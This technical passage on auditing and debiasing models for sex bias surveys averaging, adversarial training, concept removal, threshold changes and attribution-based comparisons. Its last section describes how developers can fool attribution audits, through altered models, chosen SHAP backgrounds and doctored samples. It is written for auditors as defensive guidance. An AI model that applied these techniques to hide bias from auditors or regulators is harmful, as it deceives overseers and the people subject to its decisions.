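Here f is the model trained with sex as an input, and P(man) and P(woman) are the shares of men and women in the data. The bank runs each application twice and takes the weighted average, so it doesn't need to know the applicant's sex.

Suppose half of the bank's clients are men and its past decisions added 0.20 to every man's score. One column records whether a client shops at a hardware store, which 80% of the men and 20% of the women do. Shopping there has nothing to do with repayment, and the remaining inputs are unrelated to both sex and shopping. A linear model would then learn these weights:

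| | Weight on sex | Weight on shopping | Gap in average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with sex | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Sex dropped before training | none | 0.12 | 0.072 |
| Trained with sex, then averaged | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, a woman who shops at the hardware store gains 0.12, and a man who doesn't shop there does not get that gain. In the third row, everyone gets 0.10.

Grabowicz and colleagues tested averaging on COMPAS, German Credit and Adult with logistic regression. It removed the influence of the protected attribute and preserved the influence of the two inputs most correlated with it. Most of the rival methods produced smaller selection-rate gaps, but they lost significant accuracy and either used the protected attribute or changed the influence of a correlated input. Averaging is meant to leave some of the gap in place. If men earn more and income is a legitimate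 input, the resulting difference in selection rates remains.

Sometimes the other input is itself a product of discrimination, such as a salary from an employer that has underpaid women. Grabowicz and colleagues would then use the same procedure to correct the salary before correcting the loan model. Averaging is also likely to work badly when a proxy nearly duplicates sex, as "husband" does in Adult. Training can't reliably separate the two, so the proxy's weight may include some of the effect of sex, which averaging doesn't remove.

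### Neutralising sex in a picture

An image has no sex column to drop, but a developer can edit the image itself. In *Hybrid Vision-Transformer—GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X-Ray Diagnosis*, Solomon, Alsahag and Mohammadi Ziabari (2026) trained a network to redraw X-rays so that the patient's sex is harder to recognise, then trained a diagnosis model on the redrawn images. They used 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients.

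A separate classifier recognised sex with an AUC of 0.997 before the edit and 0.83 after it, so much of the information survived. The diagnosis model's average AUC fell from 0.802 to 0.776. Solomon and colleagues compared it with balanced sampling and with mixup, which trains on blends of pictures from different groups. The figures below are medians over 15 diagnostic labels:

| | AUC for the worse-off sex | AUC gap between the sexes |
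|---|---|---|
| Original images | 0.760 | 0.031 |
| Balanced sampling | 0.749 | 0.030 |
| Mixup | 0.628 | 0.036 |
| Redrawn images, transformer version | 0.746 | 0.026 |
| Redrawn images, convolutional version | 0.486 | 0.022 |

The transformer version narrowed the gap by 0.005, but accuracy for the worse-off sex fell by 0.014. The model with the smallest gap does no better than guessing, which is a good reason to always report accuracy for each sex alongside the gap.

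Stronger edits do not solve the problem. At full strength, the classifier's AUC for sex fell to 0.016, which Solomon and colleagues describe as nearly complete suppression. But an AUC that close to zero means the classifier is almost always wrong, so the edited images carry clear signs of the opposite sex. Reversing the classifier's answers would recover the patient's sex almost perfectly.

### Penalising the attribution to sex

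A developer can also build the audit's own measure into the training loss:

L = L_task + λ × (1/n) Σᵢ |φ_sex(xᵢ)|

L_task is the usual loss, φ_sex(xᵢ) is the attribution to sex for example i, and n is the number of examples. A larger λ penalizes attribution to sex more heavily and usually reduces accuracy more. For a table, averaging sex out makes the score exactly zero without tuning, so the penalty is mainly of interest for images, where φ_sex can be the relevance inside a marked region. *From Hope to Safety* (2023) found that a penalty on regions of the input could train a network to ignore a false cue only if the cue had a definite location.

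Not every penalty that uses SHAP limits direct use. Hickey, Di Stefano and Vasileiou (2020), in *Fairness by Explicability and Adversarial SHAP Learning*, fit a second, linear model that predicts the main model's output from sex alone, then penalise that model's SHAP values:

L = (1 − λ) L_task + λC Σᵢ φᵢ², where φᵢ = β(zᵢ − z̄)

C is a scaling constant, zᵢ is 1 for one sex and 0 for the other, and z̄ is its average. Since sex is the second model's only input, β is the difference between the two sexes' average outputs, so this penalty shrinks that gap, whatever causes it. The penalty requires data on sex during training but not afterwards, an advantage *Counterfactual fairness* (2020) notes for penalties of this general form.

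Once a score is part of the loss, it can no longer serve as evidence that the bias has gone. Training lowers the score in whatever way reduces accuracy least, which can mean shifting weight to a proxy. In the hardware store example, a model with no weight on sex and 0.12 on shopping gets the same score of zero for sex as a model with no weight on either. Begley and colleagues' penalised network shifted weight to a proxy on Adult, where the gap hardly changed. Evidence has to come from something the training didn't optimise, such as the decisions and errors for men and women on new cases. Hickey and colleagues say that fairness in their sense doesn't in general guarantee statistical fairness.

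The same rule applies to a penalty on the selection-rate gap. A model that can't use sex may close the gap with proxies that work in the opposite direction. In a simulation by Grabowicz and colleagues, the protected attribute had no effect on the outcome, but a relevant input was correlated with it. Training under a demographic parity constraint gave weight to a second, irrelevant input, and this weight grew as that input became more correlated with the protected attribute. Such a model can harm women whose other inputs resemble those of men, such as women with short hair, an example Grabowicz and colleagues give.

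### Adversarial fine-tuning

Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, train two models against each other. The first does the task, and the second, called the adversary, predicts sex from the first one's output. In outline:

- Adversary: choose weights U to minimise L_A(U, W)
- Classifier: choose weights W to minimise L_P(W) − α L_A(U, W)

L_P is the task loss, L_A is the adversary's loss, and α sets how strongly training favors making sex unpredictable over reducing the task loss. For demographic parity, the adversary receives only the classifier's output. For equalized odds, it also receives the true label, so the output improves its prediction of sex only if the output contains information about sex that the label lacks.

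The classifier's actual update uses this direction in place of the plain gradient:

∇L_P − proj(∇L_P) − α∇L_A

The middle term is the part of the task gradient that lies along the adversary's gradient. Subtracting it stops a step that improves task performance from also making sex easier to predict.

Zhang and colleagues applied the method to Adult, with equalized odds as the target. The gaps below follow from their counts:

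| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 84.5% |
| High-earning women identified | 325 of 590 | 327 of 590 |
| High-earning men identified | 2,062 of 3,256 | 1,840 of 3,256 |
| Women wrongly predicted to earn more | 120 of 4,831 | 313 of 4,831 |
| Men wrongly predicted to earn more | 697 of 7,604 | 533 of 7,604 |
| True positive rate gap | 0.082 | 0.011 |
| False positive rate gap | 0.067 | 0.005 |
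| Selection-rate gap | 0.172 | 0.100 |

The method worked very well by the measure it targeted. But the true positive rate gap closed because the model missed 222 more high-earning men and found only two more high-earning women. If the model's predictions decided who gets a loan, qualified women would hardly be better off.

An adversarially trained model can also keep a large attribution to sex. In a simulated example, Zhang and colleagues' original model had a weight of 0.7 on the protected attribute. After training for demographic parity, the weight was −0.6 because the model used the attribute to cancel the information a correlated input carried about it. In Begley and colleagues' corrected model on Adult, sex and relationship likewise offset the effect of marital status. A developer who is not allowed to use sex directly has to withhold it from the classifier and use it only to train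 the adversary.

The method is hard to tune. Zhang and colleagues' first models often ended up closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds, and raising α gradually during training helped. Bad settings make training diverge. A weak adversary is also a risk, because a better classifier may still be able to predict sex when the adversary can't.

Savani and colleagues adapted the idea to models that somebody has already trained. Their second network, the critic, estimates the gap μ̂ in each batch of examples from the model's internal representation. The estimate then multiplies the task loss:

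L = max{1, λ(|μ̂| − ε + δ) + 1} × L_task

Here ε is the largest gap the developer will accept and δ is a safety margin. With ε = 0.05, δ = 0.01 and λ = 10, an estimated gap of 0.14 doubles the loss, and a gap of 0.04 or less leaves it unchanged. The developer needs the model's weights and a validation set but not the original training data. Keeping the gap below the limit on new cases was harder with the tabular datasets, which had fewer rows. The method did better than simpler alternatives on CelebA, although the protected attribute in that test was skin tone rather than sex.

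### Editing internal features

Concept removal targets one feature inside the network. As in TCAV, the developer uses pictures with and without a cue, such as a necktie, to find its direction h in the internal representation. ClArC is a family of methods that use this direction. A-ClArC adds the cue's direction to the representations during fine-tuning, so that it no longer distinguishes the classes. RR-ClArC penalises the model's sensitivity to it:

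L = L_task + λ(h · ∇ₐf)²

The vector ∇ₐf shows how the output f changes with the internal representation a, so the penalty is zero when a small step along h leaves the output unchanged.

In the *From Hope to Safety* tests, RR-ClArC best balanced accuracy on clean images with accuracy on images containing the false cue. A-ClArC and a version that projects out the cue's direction usually reduced sensitivity to the cue only slightly. Accuracy on clean images can drop because the cue's direction may overlap with useful features. This would probably be a bigger problem for sex than for a necktie, since a direction that separates men from women in a face or an X-ray also contains a lot of ordinary anatomy.

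Concept removal suits cues that the audit has identified and the developer can illustrate with examples. It does not remove cues that nobody has noticed. Switching off attention heads, as in the CLIP study, is a similar but less precise edit.

### Changing thresholds

Changing the threshold alters the score required for a positive decision without changing the model. In the loan table at the start, the bank approved 80% of the men who would repay but 70% of the women. With a lower threshold for women, it could approve 32 of the 40 women who would repay and close that gap. The same threshold would also determine the false positive rate for women, so one threshold per sex can generally equalize only one of the two error rates. Closing both gaps may require the bank to decide some cases at random. Another method, reject option classification, changes only decisions about people whose scores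 are close to the threshold.

Savani and colleagues recommend such methods when the developer has no access to the model's weights or little computing time. They require the bank to know each applicant's sex, and they can give a man and a woman with the same score different decisions. The bank is then using sex directly in its decisions, even if the model never receives it.

The accuracy lost by adjusting only the outputs is less clear. Savani and colleagues found that methods that change the weights did significantly better, but they note that only those methods could optimise the combined measure of accuracy and bias used for the comparison. Begley and colleagues found almost no difference on Adult. With the selection-rate gap held to 0.10, Zhang and colleagues' adversarial method and a simple adjustment of a finished model's outputs both reached 84.7% accuracy. With the gap held to 0.02,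 they reached 83.2% and 83.3% respectively.

### Five methods on neckties and smiles

Sztukiewicz, Stępka and colleagues (2025) compared several of these remedies on the same image model in *Investigating the Relationship Between Debiasing and Artifact Removal using Saliency Maps*. They fine-tuned ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, to recognise smiling people in CelebA. The protected attribute was wearing a necktie, which is strongly correlated with being male in that dataset.

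They removed pictures to set the correlation between neckties and smiling at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8. After one pass of fine-tuning, they applied each remedy using a separate set of pictures with the same correlation, then tested the models on a set where neckties and smiling were balanced. The five remedies were threshold optimisation, the adversarial methods of Zhang and colleagues and of Savani and colleagues, A-ClArC and RR-ClArC. All five are in an open-source library for image classifiers that Stępka, Sztukiewicz and colleagues (2025) present in *DetoxAI*.

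To compare saliency maps before and after, the researchers drew a rectangle R around the usual position of the necktie. With pᵢ for a pixel's relevance, they computed:

- Rectangle Relevance Fraction: the region share from the image audit, with R as the marked region
- Average Difference in Region: the mean of (pᵢ before − pᵢ after) over the pixels in R
- Decreased Intensity Fraction: the share of pixels in R where pᵢ is lower after than before
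- Rectangle Difference Distribution Testing: 1 if a t-test across images finds lower average relevance in R after the remedy (p < 0.01), otherwise 0

For example, suppose R has four pixels with relevance 5, 3, 4 and 0 before and 2, 3, 1 and 1 after, and the whole image's relevance totals 20 both times. R's fraction of the total falls from 0.60 to 0.35, the average difference is 1.25 and the decreased fraction is 0.5.

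Before the researchers tried to remove the bias, the necktie region stood out on the maps, especially for tie-wearers who weren't smiling. For tie-wearers who were smiling, it counted strongly against the correct answer, "smiling". *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026), which returns to this case, reports that the models consistently misclassified people in neckties as not smiling. The gap in error rates between people with and without neckties grew with the correlation, whichever method the researchers used.

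The remedies changed the maps to very different degrees:

| | Relevance in the necktie region | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold optimisation | Unchanged | Accuracy fell as the correlation grew |
| Savani and colleagues' method | Modest reduction | Good on most measures |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | Modest on the averaged maps, clear on the four measures | Smallest error-rate gap |
| A-ClArC | Lower in every group | Lower accuracy |
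| RR-ClArC | Almost none left, except for tie-wearers who weren't smiling | Lower accuracy |

The ClArC methods narrowed the error-rate gap although their training does not use it. Sztukiewicz and colleagues take this as evidence that moving relevance away from the protected attribute goes with improved fairness, and vice versa. They found the same overall pattern with hats instead of neckties, and with Integrated Gradients instead of layer-wise relevance propagation.

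Threshold optimisation shows the limit of that claim. A saliency map explains the score, and the threshold applies only afterwards, so changing the threshold can narrow or widen the gap but cannot alter the map. An auditor who relied on the map could not tell whether a large gap had been closed.

The measures can also be misleading when relevance is negative. If a necktie counts against "smiling" with a relevance of −4 and a remedy brings this to 0, the average difference in signed scores is −4, which looks like a failure. The auditor can avoid this by taking absolute values before subtracting. The average difference also grows or shrinks with the scale of the scores, so the auditor should report it alongside the relevance fraction.

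### How far a necktie can stand for sex

In CelebA, a necktie is good evidence that the person is a man, but many men don't wear one. The study's error-rate gap therefore compares tie-wearers with a mixed group of men and women.

Suppose only men wear neckties, one man in five does, and the model recognises 60% of smiles among tie-wearers and 90% among everyone else. The gap between people with and without neckties is 30 percentage points. The true positive rate is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 90% = 84% for men and 90% for women, so the gap between men and women is only 6 points. Removing the necktie's effect would close both gaps. But if the model also relied on hair or make-up, a gap between men and women could remain after the necktie gap closed.

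A necktie is also unusually easy to target because it has a fixed shape and nearly always appears below the chin, so a rectangle can contain it. Signs of sex are spread over the face, hair, clothes and background, as Meister and colleagues showed with COCO. The necktie study is good evidence that adversarial fine-tuning and concept removal can reduce a model's reliance on one known, local proxy. To make the same claim about sex, a developer has to repeat the test with sex labels and measure the gaps between men and women directly.

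### Matching the remedy to the cause

These are first remedies, and a developer may need more than one.

| What the audit found | First remedy | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Flipping the sex column changes decisions without good reason | Train with sex as an input, then average it out | A near-duplicate of sex, such as "husband", keeps part of the effect |
| An input with no bearing on the task carries part of the gap | Drop that input and retrain | Another proxy takes its place |
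| An input understates women's income or ability | Correct the measurement | The correction needs evidence from outside the data |
| The training labels reflect past discrimination | Correct the labels and retrain | Rebalancing alone repeats the old decisions |
| The fine-tuning data link sex with the answer | Add or reweight examples of the rare combinations | The model memorises a few heavily weighted examples |
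| The bias comes from frozen pre-trained layers | Fine-tune every layer on balanced data | A small dataset may not be enough |
| An image model relies on one known, local cue | Remove the concept from the internal features | Useful features go with it |
| Many weak signs of sex contribute to an error-rate gap | Adversarial fine-tuning | The gap closes because one sex does worse |
| There is a gap, but the developer cannot change the weights | Adjust the thresholds | Separate thresholds use sex directly |

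## Whether attribution can tell which version is fairer

A developer who has tried several remedies must choose among the resulting versions of a model. The most thorough test of using attribution to choose, *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), counts against picking the version with the lowest attribution score for sex. It tested text classifiers that detect hate speech, not image or tabular models. Attribution helped find biased predictions within one model, but it did not reliably show which of several models was least biased.

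### Finding biased predictions within one model

Wang and colleagues used online comments that mention a race, gender or religion. They fine-tuned two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, to label comments as toxic or not, and prompted three larger models (one Llama and two Qwen) to do the same without fine-tuning. They also made versions of each model meant to be less biased.

Their main measure of bias is a flip test on text. They replaced words for one group with words for another, such as "she" with "he", and recorded how much the model's probability for its original answer changed. They then computed attribution scores with 16 variants of common methods, and scored each comment by the largest absolute attribution score among the words that name the group.

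If attribution detects bias, comments with high scores should also change most in the flip test. These are the correlations for race:

| Attribution method | BERT | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, absolute value | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Occlusion | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Gradient, L2 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 |

Occlusion's good result is not surprising, because it removes a word and records the change in output, which is close to what the flip test does. Attention uses the weights the network applies when it combines words. A gradient method gives several numbers per word, because the network represents each word as a list of numbers. The L2 version measures their overall size and ignores their signs. The mean version averages them, and Wang and colleagues think it does badly because it depends on getting the direction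 of each word's effect right. Kernel SHAP, which estimates SHAP scores by sampling, was also weak. It might do better on a table, which usually has fewer columns than a comment has words.

The better methods were useful in practice. For Qwen3-4B, the half of the predictions with the highest L2 gradient scores changed by 5.02 percentage points on average in the flip test, while the other half changed by 0.09. When Wang and colleagues asked the model whether bias had influenced its answers, it flagged only 86 of 4,000, and those changed less than the rest.

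A standard check of attribution methods did not identify the ones that correlated best with the flip test. The check removes the highest-scoring words and measures how far the model's probability falls. On BERT, DecompX did best on this check, but its correlation with the flip test was only 0.40. Absolute occlusion had the highest correlation but ranked second to last of 15 methods on the check. The replacement test that Papanikou and colleagues ran on LIME and SHAP is the same general kind of check, so it is weak evidence that those methods detect bias.

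The explanations that people found easiest to interpret were not the most reliable for judging bias either. Six annotators used explanations for 48 comments to rate how biased each prediction seemed. They found the L2 version of gradient times input easiest to interpret, but their ratings with it had a correlation of only 0.12 with the flip test, compared with 0.43 for absolute occlusion.

### Ranking several models

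Wang and colleagues ranked the versions of a model by averaging the scores for group words over a validation set of 200 to 500 comments. They compared this ranking with each version's average change in the flip test on separate test comments. As a baseline, they ran the flip test on the validation comments.

No attribution method consistently matched the baseline, which ranked the prompted models perfectly. Some methods did well in certain cases, such as L2 gradients for race and religion on BERT, but a developer could not have known in advance which would work. Attribution was also often slower. Occlusion took about four seconds per comment on Qwen3-4B, while a flip test needs only one extra run of the model for each alternative group.

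The experiment shows that a developer who can run a flip test has little reason to rank versions by attribution instead. Attribution may still contain some information about which version is fairer. The baseline had an advantage because it measured the same quantity as the final test, and each prompted model had only four versions, which would fall into the right order by chance one time in 24.

Even a perfect ranking by the flip test would not settle which version is fairest. These are four of the seven BERT versions, tested for gender bias, with all figures in percentage points:

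| Version | Flip-test change | Accuracy gap | False positive rate gap | False negative rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 0.66 | 3.30 | **0.03** | 11.98 |
| Training data balanced by group | **0.42** | 2.80 | 1.73 | 5.38 |
| Dropout (randomly switching off units in training) | 0.52 | 2.10 | 1.46 | **3.50** |
| Penalty on attention to only a few words | 0.67 | **2.05** | 0.10 | 7.11 |

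The bold figures are the lowest among all seven versions, and each measure is lowest for a different version. For race, adding training comments with the group words swapped cut the average flip-test change from 3.17 to 0.50 points but widened the false negative rate gap from 10.0 to 18.5.

Wang and colleagues also tried to predict the gaps between groups on the test set, but neither attribution scores nor the gaps measured on validation data ranked the versions better than chance. The validation sets were probably too small. For race, the accuracy gaps of the seven BERT versions were all between 0 and 3.1 points. Even with 500 validation comments from each group, the standard error of such a gap would be about 2.6 points.

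### Training with an attribution penalty

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues trained models with a penalty on attribution to group words. They tried five penalty strengths and kept the one that best balanced accuracy and a chosen fairness measure on validation data. The penalty reduced the false negative rate gap for race, gender and religion. It also considerably reduced the accuracy gap for gender and the flip-test change for race.

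With a penalty based on Integrated Gradients, BERT's false negative rate gap for race fell from 8.9 to 2.1 points, while its accuracy fell by one point. But its accuracy gap rose from 1.6 to more than 3 points, and its false positive rate gap rose from 1.0 to more than 3, even though the researchers chose the penalty strength separately for each measure. They think they got better results than Dimanov and colleagues did in 2020 because they chose the strength by a fairness measure, while Dimanov and colleagues tuned for accuracy. The researchers therefore identified the good versions by measuring fairness, not by looking for a low attribution score.

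The penalty also affected later audits. In BERT models trained to reduce racial bias, occlusion and most L2 methods could still identify biased predictions. Attention-based scores correlated much less with the flip test, especially when the penalty had used attention. Integrated Gradients also became less useful after training with a gradient-based penalty. These effects occurred without any attempt to hide bias, so an auditor should avoid the method used in training even when the developer is honest.

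### Why the ranking fails

Wang and colleagues suggest that debiasing changes a model's behaviour and, with it, the attributions, so scores from different versions are not on a common footing. Suppose an auditor scores the same three applicants under two versions of the bank's model:

| | Applicant 1 | Applicant 2 | Applicant 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A: flip-test change | 1 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
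| Version A: attribution score for sex | 2 | 4 | 12 | 6 |
| Version B: flip-test change | 2 | 5 | 11 | 6 |
| Version B: attribution score for sex | 1 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 3 |

Within each version, the attribution score is proportional to the flip-test change, so it is highest for applicant 3, who is the most affected. But the score is twice the change in version A and half the change in version B. An auditor who compared average scores would choose version B as fairer, although sex affects its outputs twice as much.

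Fine-tuning can easily produce such differences in scale. If it doubles every log-odds output, no decision changes at a probability threshold of 0.5, so all the gaps stay the same. But every SHAP score computed in log-odds doubles, and so does the flip-test change in log-odds. An auditor should therefore also count how many decisions a flip reverses.

Dividing the score for sex by the sum of all absolute scores would cancel a uniform change in scale. But this normalised score would also fall if the model relied more on income and just as much on sex. Wang and colleagues tried normalising their scores and got the best results without it.

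### Fine-tuning changes the explanations

The choice of which layers to train can also shift scores. Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *GECOBench*, took 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia's plot summaries of well-known books and wrote each in male, female and non-binary forms. They trained BERT to tell the forms apart. Only the altered words, such as "she" and "her", distinguish the forms, so a correct explanation should highlight only those words. They measured correctness as the share of attribution these words receive, much like the region share for images.

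| Layers trained | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Last layer only | 98.7% |
| Last layer, plus new word embeddings | 99.8% |
| Last layer, plus fine-tuned word embeddings | 99.8% |
| All layers | 99.7% |

The gendered words received a larger share of attribution in the two middle versions than in the first or last. The last version was within 0.1 points of the middle two in accuracy, so accuracy doesn't explain the difference.

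Wilming and colleagues attribute much of the error in the explanations to gender bias left over from pre-training. They also acknowledge that developers cannot tell from the attributions alone whether an apparent flaw comes from real model bias or something else. This matters for any audit that compares a frozen network that has a new last layer to a fully fine-tuned version, since the score for sex could change partly because the developer trained different layers.

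Oliveira, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking the Influence of Pre-training on Explanation Performance in MR Image Classification*, found a similar effect in images. They added artificial lesions to brain scans and fine-tuned VGG-16 networks to tell round lesions from irregular ones. Some networks had been pre-trained on ImageNet and others on telling women's scans from men's. The attribution maps generally marked the lesions more precisely when the researchers fine-tuned more layers, partly because those models were also more accurate. Among equally accurate models, the ones pre-trained on brain scans gave better maps. Similarly, fine-tuning could raise the share of relevance on a face by making the map more precise, even if the model relied on the face no more than before.

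### Explanations can be worse for one sex

Comparing men's and women's average scores assumes the explanations are about equally good for both. Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, tested this with six attribution methods, five language models and seven measures of explanation quality, such as how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. They used COMPAS records turned into text, the GECOBench sentences and a set of sentences about gender stereotypes.

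Of 5,040 combinations of dataset, model, method, measure and random seed, 72.4% showed a statistically significant difference between male and female examples. In 54.8%, the difference was also at least 0.2 standard deviations, which is conventionally a small effect. Neither sex consistently had better explanations.

The differences persisted when Dhaini and colleagues trained two of the models from scratch on the balanced GECOBench sentences, so biased pre-training data cannot be the only cause. However, "male" and "female" are also the labels the model predicts in that dataset, so a method that explains one label better than the other would produce the same result. Differences were less common but still frequent on COMPAS, which does not have this problem.

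For tables, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, studied explanations that imitate a model with a simpler one, as LIME does. The imitation was up to 7% less accurate for some groups than for others across four datasets, two of which they split by sex. They also proved that:

gap in the imitation's outputs − gap in the model's outputs = mean error for men − mean error for women

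Suppose the bank approves 60% of men and 40% of women, but the imitation approves 61% and 45%, so its gap is 16 points instead of 20. Suppose also that the bank's decisions stay the same after fine-tuning, but the imitation becomes more accurate and approves 61% and 41%. Its gap rises to 20 points, and an auditor could wrongly conclude that the bank's model has become more biased.

### What researchers have tested on images and tables

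Image studies that compared versions of a model had mixed results. In the necktie tests by Sztukiewicz and colleagues, relevance mostly fell along with the error-rate gap. In Tong and Kagal's models of doctors and nurses, however, the number of suspicious maps did not follow the accuracy gap.

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, offer a way to check an attribution method before relying on it. They trained models on pictures of ten types of scene and varied how many of the types, from one to all ten, had a dog pasted into every picture. The dog is a strong clue to the scene when only one type has it, but no clue when all ten do. Removing the dog cut accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78% in the model trained with dogs in one type of scene, and hardly changed it in the model trained with dogs in all ten. A good attribution method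 should therefore give the dog a higher score in the first model. An auditor could do the same with sex by training one version on data in which sex strongly predicts the answer and another on balanced data.

*The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (Anderson and Visweswaran, 2025) compared tabular models' SHAP feature rankings before and after training that limited racial gaps in error rates. On COMPAS, the gap for logistic regression fell from at least 0.31 to at most 0.065, but the rankings before and after had a correlation of 0.95. A neural network's gap fell by a similar amount, but its ranking changed much more (a correlation of 0.67). The change in ranking was therefore a poor guide to how much fairer the model became.

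None of these studies repeats the central test by Wang and colleagues, which ranks many fine-tuned versions of a model by their attribution score for sex and compares that ranking with flip-test results. Attribution might do better on tables. In a linear model like the bank's, the SHAP difference between men and women matches the flip test, so both would rank the versions the same way, but the flip test is simpler. Images are likely to be harder than text because it is more difficult to change only a person's sex in a photograph.

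A score in the same units as the gap would also be easier to compare across versions whose outputs have different scales. *Fair Feature Importance Scores via Feature Occlusion and Permutation* (2026) proposes shuffling one feature's values among people, or retraining without the feature, and recording how a fairness measure changes. If shuffling the sex column narrows the selection-rate gap from 0.20 to 0.12, the column's score is 0.08. The score still measures only what that one column contributes.

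### A rule for comparing versions

These results support using attribution to find problems within each version and a direct measure to choose between versions. In practice:

1. **Name the deciding measure first.** For direct use of sex, this is the flip test. For unequal decisions or errors, it is the relevant gap. Choosing afterwards would let the developer pick whichever measure favours the preferred version.
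2. **Hold everything else fixed.** As in any audit, both versions need the same cases, sex labels and attribution settings. The developer should also set the thresholds by the same rule and, where possible, train the same layers.
3. **Use two methods that work differently.** For images and text, combine occlusion with a gradient method that ignores signs. For tables, combine interventional SHAP with shuffling. Neither should be the method used in a training penalty.
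4. **Check the methods on known cases.** Train one version to rely heavily on sex and confirm that its score is higher.
5. **Look for problems within each version.** Run flip tests on the cases with the highest scores, and on some with low scores to see what the methods miss.
6. **Decide on new cases.** Compare the versions by the measure named in step 1, and report accuracy for each sex. In one of Anderson and Visweswaran's neural networks, the error-rate gap narrowed because the model stopped finding almost any urinary infections, with the share it caught falling from 52% to 1%.

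The final comparison needs enough people, but it is much more precise if the bank tests both versions on the same ones. Suppose the bank tests 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and approves about 60% of the men and 40% of the women. If it used a separate sample of this size for each version, the difference between the two selection-rate gaps would have a standard error of about 3.1 points. If it used the same people for both and the versions disagreed on 5% of cases, the standard error would be about 1 point. A 3-point improvement would be indistinguishable from chance with separate samples, but fairly clear with a shared one.

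If the attribution score for sex and the fairness measure chosen at the start disagree, the auditor should look for the cause, such as a proxy for sex or a new threshold, but still use the chosen measure to decide which version is fairer.

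## When the audited party can shape the result

The comparisons so far assume that the developer wants to know whether the model is biased. A bank facing a lawsuit or a regulator may want a low attribution score for sex regardless of how the model behaves, and researchers have shown that such scores are possible. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) made discriminating models appear harmless under both methods. In *You shouldn't trust me*, Dimanov and colleagues altered an existing model so that many attribution methods ranked a sensitive feature as unimportant, with little loss of accuracy. Wang and colleagues could still find biased predictions with occlusion after training with an attribution penalty, but they weren't trying to hide the bias.

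These are laboratory demonstrations. There seems to be no documented case of a company deceiving an attribution audit of a model in use, though a successful deception would be unlikely to leave a public record. The nearest case concerns advertising. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names Japanese regulators used to search its public ad library for scam advertisements. Meta then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scams it found, so the regulators saw fewer of them. The case did not involve attribution or sex bias, but it shows that a large company has changed what regulators see based on what they were checking.

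### What the developer should not control

Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, separate cooperative settings from adversarial ones. Data scientists who debug their own company's model gain nothing by choosing a flattering explanation. A bank that has to justify a rejection to the applicant might. In an adversarial setting, an auditor should distrust an attribution score if the developer controlled any of the following:

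| What the developer controlled | What could be wrong | What the auditor should do |
|---|---|---|
| The attribution method and its settings | Another accepted method gives sex a higher score | Fix the method and settings before anyone computes a score |
| The background data | The chosen background makes the score for sex small | Choose the background independently |
| The cases | The sample leaves out the people the model treats worst | Draw cases from the full record of decisions |
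| The model version | A different model makes the real decisions | Compare its outputs with decisions that real applicants received, or require a cryptographic proof |
| Access to the decisions | The explanations describe something other than what the model does | Refuse to rely on explanations alone |

The choice of background can reduce a SHAP value to zero. In the linear example where the bank adds 0.20 to every man's score, a woman's SHAP value for sex is −0.20 times the share of men in the background. If the bank compares each rejected woman only with other women, her SHAP value for sex is zero. The bank could defend this as a comparison with similar applicants. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) gives the same warning about baselines for neural networks.

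An auditor who has to accept the developer's sample can test whether it resembles the full data, but such tests miss some altered samples. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) measured fairness as the ratio of two groups' selection rates. Statistical tests easily detected samples in which individual people's characteristics had been changed, but they missed other altered samples on three datasets, two of which needed only small changes. Alterations were easier to detect in larger samples. On one dataset, an altered sample could go undetected if it contained 10% of the original data but not if it contained 20%. On several datasets, altered samples generally could not reach a ratio of 0.8 without being detected.

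### Defensible methods with different answers

A developer can also mislead an auditor without altering anything, because accepted attribution methods often produce different attributions for the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use these methods at work, and 21 said they had often encountered such disagreements. Most judged disagreement by comparing the top features, their order and their signs. Nearly all thought the raw scores of different methods weren't comparable.

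Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four datasets. One measure, feature agreement, is the share of the top k features that two methods have in common. Even high agreement may not be enough for a sex-bias audit. If two top-five lists differ only because one includes sex and the other includes income, their agreement is 0.8.

For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of explanation methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants. For images, agreement depended on whether the methods scored whole patches of a picture or single pixels. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored patches, and 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored pixels.

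Some of this disagreement is harmless. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that disagreement between two methods indicates a fault in a method only when both explain the same output with the same baseline and the same rule for filling in missing features. Otherwise they compute different quantities, which need not match. An auditor who finds a disagreement should therefore check the outputs and features first, then the filling-in rule.

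That doesn't protect someone who sees only one of the scores. In the example where the model approves only full-time workers, a man's score for sex was 0 under interventional SHAP and 0.15 under conditional SHAP. Both are correct, and the bank can truthfully report the zero. Practitioners who see both scores also have little basis for choosing between them. Krishna and colleagues showed data scientists and researchers pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve the conflict.

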